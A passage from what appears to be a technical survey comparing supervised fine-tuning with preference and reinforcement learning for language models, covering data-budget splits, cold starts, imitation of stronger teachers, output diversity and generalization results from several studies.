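The negative interactions on AlpacaEval, such as −7.64 points for Qwen2.5 7B, mean that the gains from SFT and RLSR usually overlapped. RLSR alone beat SFT alone in nine of the study's twelve combinations of base model, dataset and embedding model. All three exceptions used INFINITY, the dataset that produced much better SFT models. RLSR's average lead over SFT was 5.5 points with TULU and 1.8 points with INFINITY. Better demonstrations narrowed the advantage over SFT, as they did in the ShareGPT experiments, although this study used no stronger critic.

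On IFEval, which tests how well models follow explicit instructions, the interaction depends heavily on the base model. The table shows the change in score, in points, when Wang and colleagues applied RLSR with the smaller embedding model.

| Base model and dataset | RLSR on the base model | RLSR on the SFT model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TULU | +2.63 | +4.32 | +1.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, INFINITY | −0.60 | +0.36 | +0.96 |
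| Qwen2.5 7B, TULU | +11.63 | +9.96 | −1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, INFINITY | +13.55 | +4.32 | −9.23 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, TULU | +11.15 | +7.31 | −3.84 |

Most of these interactions are small enough to be noise, but their signs vary with the base model. The Llama base model followed only 18 percent of the instructions before training, and RLSR could improve it only a little. The Qwen base models started at 42 and 49 percent, so RLSR had many compliant responses to reinforce and could produce much of the gain that SFT would have. SFT thus looks more like a precondition for RLSR when the base model rarely follows instructions, and more like a substitute for RLSR when it often does.

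The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SFT. Wang and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for RLSR to each model family but ran SFT at a single rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, and other experiments have found that lower rates can improve SFT models. RLSR also takes much more computation, because the model must generate responses during training. RLSR never scores a response above the demonstration, whereas a learned reward model could, so RLSR has less to add to SFT than ordinary RLHF does.

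### What the teacher passes on

Replacing reinforcement learning with SFT on a strong model's answers requires a strong model to begin with. In these experiments, that model had usually been trained with reinforcement learning itself. Tunstall and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 as products of RLHF. A student that imitates such a model learns from the results of its RLHF.

The SFT loss makes this precise. If π_T is the teacher's policy, the student's average loss on the teacher's responses is

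$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(\pi_T) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The teacher's entropy, H(π_T), does not depend on the student, so the loss is lowest when the student's policy equals the teacher's. If reinforcement learning had raised the teacher's share of good answers from 50 to 73 percent, a student that copied the teacher perfectly would also give good answers 73 percent of the time. It would do so without using a reward model, because the teacher's policy already includes the reweighting that the reward produced.

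The GPT-4 results suggest that a developer who can use such a teacher may lose little by skipping preference training. But someone had to train the first good teacher, and the developer of the strongest model has no better one to copy. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) notes that the teacher's abilities roughly cap what imitation can achieve. A student needs another signal, such as preferences or a verifiable reward, to surpass the teacher.

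Models trained on answers from GPT-3.5, which had been through RLHF, still improved with feedback from GPT-4, so inheriting the results of RLHF was not always enough. The gain depended on whether the critic could recognize better answers than the teacher wrote.

A cleaner experiment would collect demonstrations from one model before and after its reinforcement learning, train a student on each set, and then give both students the same preference training. If preference training helped the second student less, the teacher's reinforcement learning would be substituting for the student's. None of the experiments above includes this test. Demonstrations written by people avoid the influence of a teacher's reinforcement learning, which is one reason LIMA, whose training answers came mostly from people, remains informative.

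### What imitation fails to copy

Gudibande and colleagues tested how much of ChatGPT's ability a weaker model could acquire by imitating it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

On tests of general knowledge, factual questions and coding, however, more imitation data raised scores little or not at all, and sometimes lowered them, whereas a larger base model raised them steadily. The imitation models had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA model also did so 13 percent of the time and the imitation model with the most data 81 percent, close to the 83 percent for a second sample from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative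 tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine learning topic in ChatGPT's format but got it completely wrong.

Narrow imitation worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 examples in the style of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, and trained models on only those examples. The table gives scores on Natural Questions.

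| Model | No imitation | Broad conversations | Targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, 11 points above the larger model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on targeted examples cut that gap to 4 points, while broad conversations widened it to 16. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use the knowledge it already has. They add that demonstrations full of facts the model hasn't learned may train it to guess.

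These results show limits to imitation, but they are weak evidence that reinforcement learning would do better. ChatGPT's knowledge came largely from pretraining, and a reward model could not have put that knowledge into LLaMA either. Imitation did pass on traits such as format, tone and a tendency to refuse, which are much of what preference training is meant to shape. The imitation models also became less toxic because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. Gudibande and colleagues mention that using the stronger model for RLHF might improve on imitation, but they did not try it.

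The study also casts doubt on the main evidence that SFT can replace RL. GPT-4 rated the imitation models much as the crowd workers did, so it too gave them credit for style. AlpacaEval relies on similar judges, so a model trained with SFT on GPT-4's answers could have a high win rate and still be weak on facts. Ruling this out would require tests with checkable answers as well as win rates.

Wang and colleagues' results provide a partial check on newer base models. Broad instruction data still added no general knowledge. SFT lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, in all six combinations of base model and dataset. The loss ranged from 8.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B with TULU to less than 0.1 for Qwen2.5 32B with INFINITY. Some skills did improve. Llama's score on school mathematics rose from 49.8 to 58.6 after SFT on TULU. RLSR on the same demonstrations kept every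 MMLU score within 0.4 points of the base model's, so the data alone cannot account for the losses. SFT's higher learning rate may be part of the reason.

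## Experiments that divide a fixed data budget between demonstrations and preferences

A developer with a fixed budget for training data can spend it on demonstrations, preference pairs or both. Economists study the same choice when a firm divides a budget between two inputs, such as labor and machinery. They ask how much of one input would make up for losing a unit of the other. Here, that means asking how many demonstrations one preference pair can replace.

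### Two inputs and one budget

Let Q(D, P) be the score of a model trained with SFT on D demonstrations and then on P preference pairs. The combinations of D and P that give the same score form a trade-off line. At any point on the line, the number of demonstrations that one more pair can replace is

$$R = \frac{\partial Q / \partial P}{\partial Q / \partial D}$$

If the line is straight, R is the same everywhere and the two kinds of data are perfect substitutes, so the developer should buy only one kind. If a pair always replaces half a demonstration, pairs are the better buy when they cost less than half as much. If the line bends towards the origin, each further pair replaces fewer demonstrations than the last, and the best purchase is usually a mixture. The developer should shift money from one kind to the other until R equals the price of a pair divided by the price of a demonstration.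 If the line has a right angle, the two kinds are useful only in a fixed proportion, so prices don't affect the best mixture.

Changing the scale from percentage points to log-odds changes the labels on the trade-off lines but not their positions, so R does not depend on the choice of scale, as the interaction does. But R does not measure whether one method raises the gain from the other, which is what the interaction measures. Suppose D demonstrations add √D points to a model's score and P preference pairs add √P points. Four hundred examples of one kind add 20 points, while 200 of each add about 28. The mixture adds more even though the interaction is zero, because each kind of data has diminishing returns. A mixture that beats both extremes is therefore not enough to show that the two methods are complements.

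### Over a thousand training runs

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested different splits between demonstrations and preferences in more than 1,000 training runs. Their budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, with a demonstration and a preference pair counting as one example each. Demonstrations made up 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 percent of each budget and preferences made up the rest, and SFT always came first. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with smaller versions of both as a check. They trained and tested each model on a single task.

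| Task | Training data | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Summaries of Reddit posts, and human comparisons of summaries | How often GPT-4o prefers the model's summary to a reference |
| Helpfulness | HelpSteer, a public collection of rated responses | How often GPT-4o prefers the model's response to a reference |
| Instruction following | Tülu 3's data for this skill | IFEval |
| School mathematics | Solutions written by GPT-4o, and a small model's solutions graded by GPT-4o | Accuracy on GSM8K |

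Most runs in these experiments used DPO, and some used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from responses marked as good or bad instead of from pairs. Neither method uses a reward model or reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The two methods gave similar patterns.

With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. As the budget grew, the best mix contained a larger share of preference data, often about three preference pairs for every demonstration. Models trained on preferences alone did worse than models trained on both.

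The advantage of SFT at small budgets may be partly due to the training settings. With 100 pairs, two passes through the data and 16 pairs per update, DPO makes only about 12 updates, and its learning rate was a tenth of SFT's. These updates may have been too few and too small to change the model much. The threshold of 1,000 examples is therefore approximate and could differ under other settings.

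At larger budgets, the division of the data could matter more than the amount. On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. The larger dataset had more of both kinds of data (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 preference pairs, compared with 1,250 and 3,750), so the result doesn't show how many demonstrations a pair can replace. It shows that the extra data brought no visible gain. Either the model learned almost nothing from the later demonstrations, or a long SFT stage made it a worse starting point for DPO. Wang, Cheng and colleagues similarly found that results after DPO stopped improving once SFT had run for a fairly short time.

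The five splits still give a rough idea of R. At large budgets, a model trained on 75 percent demonstrations improved when preference pairs replaced some of them, so a pair was worth more than one demonstration at that split. For a model trained only on pairs, replacing some with demonstrations helped, so a pair was worth less than one demonstration. A curved trade-off line would produce this pattern.

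### The cold start

DPO on the base model improved the smaller models little or not at all on any task. With larger models and more data, it eventually improved instruction following and summarization, which depend heavily on style. It brought only modest gains on mathematics.

To see how much supervised fine-tuning was needed, Raghavendra and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a fixed budget of 10,000 examples and used 10, 1 or 0 percent of it for demonstrations. Using less than a tenth of the budget for demonstrations improved results on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, by 15 to 20 percent. Instruction following improved more gradually.

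They then read 50 of the models' answers to GSM8K problems and noted whether each was correct, contained any multi-step reasoning, and followed the exact format specified in the prompt. The base model often gave only a bare answer, despite an instruction to solve the problem step by step. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it attempted multi-step reasoning more often, but it did not learn the format and its accuracy hardly improved. Using a tenth of the budget for SFT fixed the format and raised accuracy substantially. The lengths of the 50 answers show the same difference.

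| Training of the Llama model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|
| None | 289 |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 426 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 pairs | 446 |
| 10,000 pairs | 568 |
| *Answers in the training data* | *457* |

DPO alone produced answers longer than those in the training data, and many rambled. One problem asked for the price of a pair of boots, which was $104. The base model replied only that they cost $200. The model trained only on preference pairs numbered its steps but repeated the same equation over and over. The model trained on 1,000 demonstrations set out clear steps but subtracted $5 instead of adding it, and answered $94. The model trained on both demonstrations and preference pairs answered $104.

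Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the failure to the gap between the base model's style and the one mathematics requires. DPO penalizes departures from its reference model, and here the reference was a base model that rarely reasoned in steps. When SFT comes first, the reference already has the right style, so DPO can improve the answers without moving far from it. As this explanation predicts, weakening the penalty by lowering β improved the preference-only model's mathematics, but only slightly.

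The way they made the mathematics pairs suggests another cause. Both solutions in each pair came from a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that had already learned the format from 1,000 demonstrations. Many pairs would therefore have contrasted a better and a worse solution in the same format, and a model would learn little about the format from those pairs. Demonstrations teach the format directly, and a few are enough. In the earlier study of SFT by Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, most formatting errors were gone after 100 examples.

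This procedure may also have made a small amount of SFT look better than it would elsewhere. After 1,000 demonstrations, the Llama model closely resembled the one that generated the pairs, so DPO was training it on responses much like its own, an advantage the base model lacked. The budget for training on preferences alone did not count the 1,000 demonstrations used to make the pairs.

Preferences also added less after SFT on mathematics than on style. Mathematics was the task that most needed demonstrations before preference training, and even the best mixture was only modestly better there than SFT alone, so preferences added little to a well-trained SFT model.

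### What the data costs

A data budget counted in examples gives a demonstration and a preference equal weight, even if one costs more. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each mathematics demonstration from GPT-4o and $0.0011 for each preference. At these prices, $11 buys 10,000 preferences or about 4,800 demonstrations. A developer who spends $2.30 of that on 1,000 demonstrations can still buy about 7,900 preferences.

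Human annotation costs hundreds of times as much. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a preference, so 10,000 human preferences would cost $6,700. They put the cost ratio of human demonstrations to human preferences between 2:1 and 1:1, but the prices they cite give a range of about 0.75:1 to 1.5:1. On short tasks, a human demonstration may therefore cost no more than a preference. A long answer that only an expert can write would cost far more. Computing costs were small by comparison, since an hour on a GPU rented for $1.75 was enough to train the Llama model on 10,000 examples.

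To see how prices change the best split, they recalculated the results for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and instruction following with a demonstration costing 10, 5, 2, 1 or 0.2 times as much as a preference. At most of these ratios, it was best to buy some demonstrations first and spend most of the remaining money on preferences. Spending a large share on demonstrations made sense only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than preferences.

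This supports treating the two as partial substitutes once the model has had some SFT. If they were useful only in a fixed proportion, the best number of preferences per demonstration would stay the same whatever they cost. Without that initial SFT, preferences are a poorer substitute, especially on mathematics, where thousands of extra preference pairs could not make up for the missing demonstrations. A little SFT is therefore close to a precondition for preference training.

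A preference might replace more demonstrations in ordinary RLHF than it did here, since Swamy and colleagues got considerably better results from the same comparisons with online training than with offline DPO. The summarization and helpfulness results are also somewhat uncertain because they depend on GPT-4o's judgments. The IFEval and GSM8K results do not depend on its judgments, although GPT-4o did supply the mathematics training data.

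### Many splits come close to the best

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, repeated the experiment with more models, of up to 14 billion parameters. They looked for splits that came close to the best one rather than for the single best. They mostly used budgets of 5,000 to 15,000 examples, because with less data the ranking of the splits changed erratically from one budget to the next. This instability is another reason to treat the threshold of 1,000 examples as approximate.

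For most tasks, the splits that kept at least 90 percent of the best score covered 55 to 75 percent of the possible range. If demonstrations and preference pairs have the same price, moving along this range swaps one for the other at a one-to-one rate and hardly changes the score. The trade-off line must therefore be nearly parallel to the budget line, as it would be for close substitutes with an R of about one.

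A flat range can also mean that more data of either kind would barely improve the model. That would explain why the scores for different splits converged as budgets grew. The tolerance is also generous, because it is a share of the whole score rather than of the improvement from training. On helpfulness, Qwen2.5 7B scored about 2.0 before any training and about 2.3 at the larger budgets. Ninety percent of 2.3 is 2.07, so the untrained model almost meets the threshold.

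The choice matters more under a stricter tolerance. The table shows how often a larger model stayed within 5 or 10 percent of its best score when the split was chosen in one of two ways: always dividing the budget in half, or trying five splits on the smallest model in the same family and reusing those that worked well.

| Models and task | Half and half, within 5% | Small-model test, within 5% | Half and half, within 10% | Small-model test, within 10% |
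|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 20% | 95% | 70% | 100% |
| Llama, instruction following | 40% | 95% | 70% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5, instruction following | 60% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Testing five splits on a model with 1 billion parameters took about as much computing time as one run at 8 billion, so avoiding a poor split this way takes little computation. The test also needs no theory of how the two kinds of data interact.

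The range generally widened as Wang, Verma and colleagues raised the price of a demonstration from one to ten times that of a preference pair. They also tried fixing GPU time, of which a DPO example used twice as much as an SFT example. On mathematics, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model then had only one split within 10 percent of its best score, and for the 8-billion model such splits covered a quarter of the full range. The two kinds of data are therefore not always interchangeable. In the tests with unequal annotation prices, the researchers left out preference training without SFT because it consistently did worse than the other splits.

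They also replaced DPO with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. Only the helpfulness task used a learned reward model. The rewards for mathematics and instruction following came from rules, and the reward for summarization measured overlap with a reference summary. Again, many splits came close to the best one, though the results fluctuated more, especially on helpfulness. This is some evidence that the pattern carries over to reward-model RL, but the same reward model supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would still score well. The budget also left out the preference data used to train the reward model, which already existed.

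### Cold starts in reinforcement learning

The cold start in DPO comes from the reference model and the data, whereas in reinforcement learning it arises when the model never produces a good answer to reinforce. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, isolated the reinforcement learning problem with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping around to zero after nine. The test problems combined two to four operations, and the model earned a reward only if every step was right.

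Qu first used SFT to teach three small models each operation separately, and they learned the individual operations almost perfectly. Some copies then received 100 or 300 demonstrations of combined operations, and every copy went through the same GRPO training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new combinations before and after GRPO.

| Model | No combined demonstrations | 100 | 300 |
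|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0 → 0 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 75.1 → 98.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0 → 0 | 4.6 → 31.1 | 19.2 → 86.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 → 47.6 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 96.0 → 98.9 |

Without combined demonstrations, neither Qwen model improved. After 100 demonstrations, RL added 39 and 27 points. Gemma improved without demonstrations. Before GRPO, it had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each, and these rare successes were apparently enough for GRPO to improve it.

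For Gemma, the two kinds of training soon became substitutes. The gain from RL fell from 43 points after 100 demonstrations to 3 points after 300. The gain in log-odds fell too, from 3.6 to 1.3, so the ceiling at 100 percent does not fully explain the drop. Qwen3's gain also fell in points, from 39 to 24, but rose in log-odds, from 2.5 to 3.3. Qwen2.5 gained more from RL after 300 demonstrations than after 100 on both scales. How many demonstrations are enough therefore depends on the model.

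A little SFT can matter a lot when rewards are all or nothing. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) study a learner that makes T yes-or-no decisions in a row. SFT supplies a label for every decision, while RL rewards the learner only if all of them are right. If each decision is right with probability *p*, the learner earns a reward with probability *p*ᵀ. With 12 decisions, a learner that guesses earns a reward about once in 4,100 attempts, but if SFT raises *p* from 50 to 80 percent, it earns one about once in 15.

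They saw a similar delay in a real language model, OLMo 2 1B, trained on GSM8K. Its reward initially stayed near zero under RL alone but rose faster when SFT came first. A learned reward model also ranks failed answers, so it should make this cold start less severe without removing it.

### Dividing problems by difficulty and computing time by stage

Some later studies examine which examples each stage should get, as well as how many. In *DeReason*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate the difficulty of science and mathematics problems from 1 to 5. They used the problems rated 1 to 3 for SFT, with answers from a small instruction-tuned model, and kept the harder ones for GRPO. Another model checked each final answer against a reference answer, so the reward relied on a model's judgment of correctness rather than preference.

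The table gives average scores on four reasoning tests for Qwen3 4B trained on one of their two datasets.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9 |
| RL on all problems | 37.6 |
| SFT on all problems | 41.8 |
| SFT, then RL on a random selection | 42.9 |
| SFT on easier problems, then RL on harder ones | 43.8 |

Using both methods scored 1.1 points higher than SFT alone when the problems for RL were chosen at random, and 2.0 points higher when RL got the harder ones. The improvement came on the tests that demand more reasoning, with none on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge. Hu and colleagues call the two methods complementary, but diminishing returns to each could produce the same ranking. The benefit may also come partly from reserving mathematics for RL, since mathematics made up about 78 percent of the problems rated 4 for difficulty and 96 percent of those rated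 5.

In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided eight passes through the training data between SFT and RL that rewarded success at the task. On DNA problems like those in training, accuracy peaked at about 94 to 95 percent with a few passes of SFT and the rest of RL, and RL alone did worse than the mixtures. But a pass of RL takes more computation than a pass of SFT, so the different splits did not use the same amount of computation.

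Patel and colleagues use their mathematical model to divide a compute budget between SFT and RL. When SFT labels are often wrong, SFT alone beats RL alone at small budgets because it makes progress before RL starts to receive rewards. RL alone does better at larger budgets because it doesn't train on the bad labels. SFT followed by RL beats either one alone across the limited budgets they studied. For a given level of pretraining, a larger budget shifts the best division towards SFT, since a longer SFT stage also raises the level that RL eventually reaches.

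In the DPO experiments, by contrast, larger budgets favored preferences. The two results aren't directly comparable because in the mathematical model computation is the only constraint and fresh labels are always available, whereas demonstrations in the DPO experiments came from a limited budget and stopped helping.

In the same model, noisier SFT labels increase the share of the budget that should go to RL. This result depends partly on the assumption that rewards are always correct, which suits a verifiable reward better than a learned one. A reward model trained on noisy preferences would pass some of that noise on to the policy, so poor annotators could make both stages worse. As *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes, learned feedback also uses part of a fixed RL compute budget, which leaves less for sampling responses and updating the policy.

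## Tests on unfamiliar inputs, output variety and forgetting

The experiments on data budgets mostly scored each model on the kind of task it was trained on. Two models with equal scores on those tasks can still differ in how they handle unfamiliar requests, how varied their answers are and how much they have forgotten. If instruction tuning and reward-model RL differ in these ways, a developer could have reason to use both even when either would be enough for the original task.

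Test inputs are out-of-distribution when they differ in kind from the training inputs. For example, a news article is out-of-distribution for a model trained to summarize Reddit posts. Most studies that compare SFT and RL on such inputs use verifiable rewards, so their results may not apply to RLHF.

### Unfamiliar inputs with a learned reward model

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used reward models trained on human preferences. They compared an SFT model with an RLHF model, made by training the SFT model further with PPO. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, which generates 16 responses from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This method uses the reward model without changing the policy, so it helps separate the value of the reward model from the effect of RL. The main models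 were all versions of LLaMA 7B.

For summarization, they reused Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit posts and human comparisons, and tested the models on new Reddit posts and on news articles. For instruction following, they took existing models from AlpacaFarm, a research project on learning from human feedback. AlpacaFarm's SFT model had been trained to imitate answers by text-davinci-003. They tested the AlpacaFarm models on new instructions of the same kind, on AlpacaEval, and on instructions with several linked steps. One such multi-step instruction asked for a summary of the Cold War's history, an explanation of its outcome and a discussion of its significance today. GPT-4 compared every response with a reference response.

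| Unfamiliar test | Ranking, best first | Fall in win rate from familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | About the same for all three |
| AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | About the same for all three |
| Instructions with several steps | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF |

The RLHF model beat the SFT model on every test, but it already had most of its lead on news articles and AlpacaEval when tested on familiar inputs. Its performance fell much less than the SFT model's only on multi-step instructions, the hardest change for the instruction-following models. When GPT-4 compared the two models' answers directly, the RLHF model's win rate was about 3.5 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions, which is a small sign of better generalization.

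The reward model lost little accuracy between Reddit and news summaries, agreeing with human comparisons 75.8 percent of the time on Reddit and 71.6 percent on news. People also agree with each other less about the news summaries. Kirk and colleagues conclude that best-of-16 did worse on news because the SFT model generated worse candidates, not because the reward model chose badly among them. This fits the theory that judging is easier to learn than generating.

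GPT-4 may have exaggerated the difference between the RLHF and SFT models on news summaries. In a check on 25 articles, it preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24 percent of the time and the SFT model's 8 percent of the time, while human raters preferred each model's summaries to the reference 30 percent of the time. The sample is too small to overturn the main result, and Stiennon and colleagues' labelers did rate an RL model well above an SFT model on news. The study that used GPT-4 also has no model trained with RL alone, so it cannot measure the interaction between SFT and RL.

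### The loss of variety

To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They counted distinct word sequences, used an embedding model to compare the summaries' meanings, and used another model to check how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied each other. They then repeated the measurements on one summary of each post, to see whether a model wrote similar text whatever the input.

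With LLaMA 7B, the RLHF model's summaries of a single post were much less varied than the SFT model's in wording and meaning, though not in logical content. The study gives exact scores for OPT, an older family of open models, and the table shows those for the largest it tested, with 6.7 billion parameters. Higher scores mean more variety.

| Measure | One post, SFT | One post, RLHF | Different posts, SFT | Different posts, RLHF |
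|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logical content | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

This RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's. Smaller OPT models and LLaMA 7B, however, lost some variety between posts. Kirk and colleagues regard this loss as evidence of mode collapse, a tendency to write in one style or on certain topics whatever the prompt. Best-of-16 kept about as much variety of wording and meaning between posts as SFT did, so the reward model alone does not explain the loss.

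The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty may explain why RL narrows the output so much more than best-of-16 sampling does. Kirk and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.05, so a lead of 0.2 points in reward multiplies a response's probability relative to another's by e⁴, or about 55, and a lead of one point multiplies it by about 485 million. Best-of-16 can raise the probability of any response by a factor of at most 16.

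Kirk and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty made summaries of the same post less varied and generally worse, although by the same formula a stronger penalty should preserve more variety. The formula describes a policy that has fully optimized its objective, and PPO may stop well short of that, so the cause of the loss remains unclear. The result comes only from summarization. A first look at the instruction-following models showed no meaningful differences, possibly because the measures work poorly on long responses.

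How much the loss of variety matters depends on the use. Someone who wants one good summary loses little if the model would write the same one again. A model that writes stories, or invents many different attacks to test another model's safety, needs variety, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be the better choice there. Using SFT and then RL does not combine their different strengths, because RL removes much of the SFT model's variety. A developer who wants both strengths could keep the SFT model and use the reward model to choose among its responses, but this requires generating many responses for each request.

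### The claim that SFT memorizes and RL generalizes

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about unfamiliar inputs in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They used verifiable rewards on two tasks with clear rules. In the first, a card game, the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model must follow written directions through city streets. It was trained to answer with compass directions such as "north" and then tested on answering with "left" and "right".

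Some versions presented the cards or streets as text and others as images. With images, Chu and colleagues also trained the model on black suits and tested it on red ones, and trained it on routes in New York and tested it in other cities. They first trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the success rates (%) on the unfamiliar versions. For new direction words, the figures are for single steps instead of whole routes.

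| Unfamiliar version | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Streets as text, new direction words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Streets as images, new direction words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, new suit color | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Streets as images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

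RL improved every score, while further SFT lowered every one. Both started from a model that had already been through SFT, so the results compare adding RL after SFT with continuing SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model on the card game, every run failed. The base model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checking program could not extract an answer, so it had no useful reward to learn from. RL therefore needed some SFT first here, but it also failed to restore performance on unfamiliar card values when SFT had gone on too long, because the model kept applying the training rule.

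Part of RL's advantage depended on explanations of errors, whereas an ordinary reward model returns only a score. The checking program identified what was wrong with an answer, and the model could then try again. With ten rounds of checking, RL improved performance on unfamiliar card values by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 points for a single round with the same computation.

### Varying the instructions

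SFT lowered per-step accuracy on the text version of the street task from 80.8 percent to 1.3 percent. Guessing directions at random would score higher, so a loss of navigation ability alone would not explain the drop. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found a simpler cause, which is that the model had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed during training.

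The experiments used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. The models learned Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the test, the prompt replaced these commands with the numbers 1 to 4. Success on this version rose briefly during SFT and then fell almost to zero.

Lin and colleagues then built a fake version of the test, in which the prompt still asked for numbers but the program accepted only the original words. The models did about as well on it as on the ordinary game. They could still solve the puzzles but ignored the new instruction, and the original test had counted those solutions as failures. Llama 3.1 8B behaved the same way in the card game, while Qwen2.5 7B kept some ability to apply new card values.

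Lin and colleagues remedied this by varying the instructions during training. For each Sokoban example, they replaced the four commands with random words and explained those words in the prompt. For the card game, they used several different values for the face cards. SFT models trained this way did much better with new commands and card values and about as well as before on the original games. The models also began to fail the fake version, as they should if they were now following the prompt.

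A model trained on many sets of command words has in effect practised learning new ones, so the test is less unfamiliar to it. RL improved Chu and colleagues' models without such variation. This advantage of RL may be small in practice, because ordinary instruction tuning already uses thousands of different instructions. SFT's dramatic failures in these games are therefore a poor guide to how it affects a general assistant.

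SFT on answers alone also did not prepare a model for harder puzzles, such as those with larger Sokoban grids, extra boxes or a fifth card. Demonstrations that included step-by-step reasoning helped considerably, and with both reasoning and varied instructions, SFT matched or surpassed RL. However, the reasoning came from correct solutions by a Qwen3 8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same games, so the SFT models benefited from RL indirectly.

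### As many examples as reinforcement learning

RL usually trains on far more responses than SFT because it samples several for each prompt. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked how much of RL's advantage comes from this difference. They trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 sets of questions from other fields, including science, planning and everyday reasoning. RL used a verifiable reward and eight responses per problem. It worked without prior SFT, unlike in Chu and colleagues' card game.

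For SFT, Hou and colleagues took solutions either from Qwen3 14B, a larger and stronger model, or from the model they had just trained with RL. Their smaller datasets had one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all. A larger set of about 39,000 matched the number of correct responses sampled during RL. The largest set, of about 138,000, matched the total number of responses sampled during RL, and about 71 percent of its solutions were wrong.

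| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | Examples for SFT | Average score outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | – | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3 14B's solutions | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the RL model's solutions | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT on Qwen3 14B's solutions | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL model's solutions | 138,264 | 43.7 |
| SFT on a mixture, 90% from the RL model | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

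The best SFT model scored 0.6 points above the RL model, which is about one standard error of the difference. The standard errors also leave out variation between training runs, so the two models are best treated as tied. With Qwen3 8B as the base model, the best mixture and RL also tied, scoring 42.6 and 42.5.

The source of the solutions mattered more than their number. With Qwen3 14B's solutions, increasing the training set from 15,607 to 138,264 examples closed only 1.8 points of the 8.9-point gap to RL. With the RL model's solutions, a similar increase closed nearly all of a 5.1-point gap. The best results therefore depended on a model that had already been through RL, just as models trained on GPT-4's outputs inherited the effects of its RLHF.

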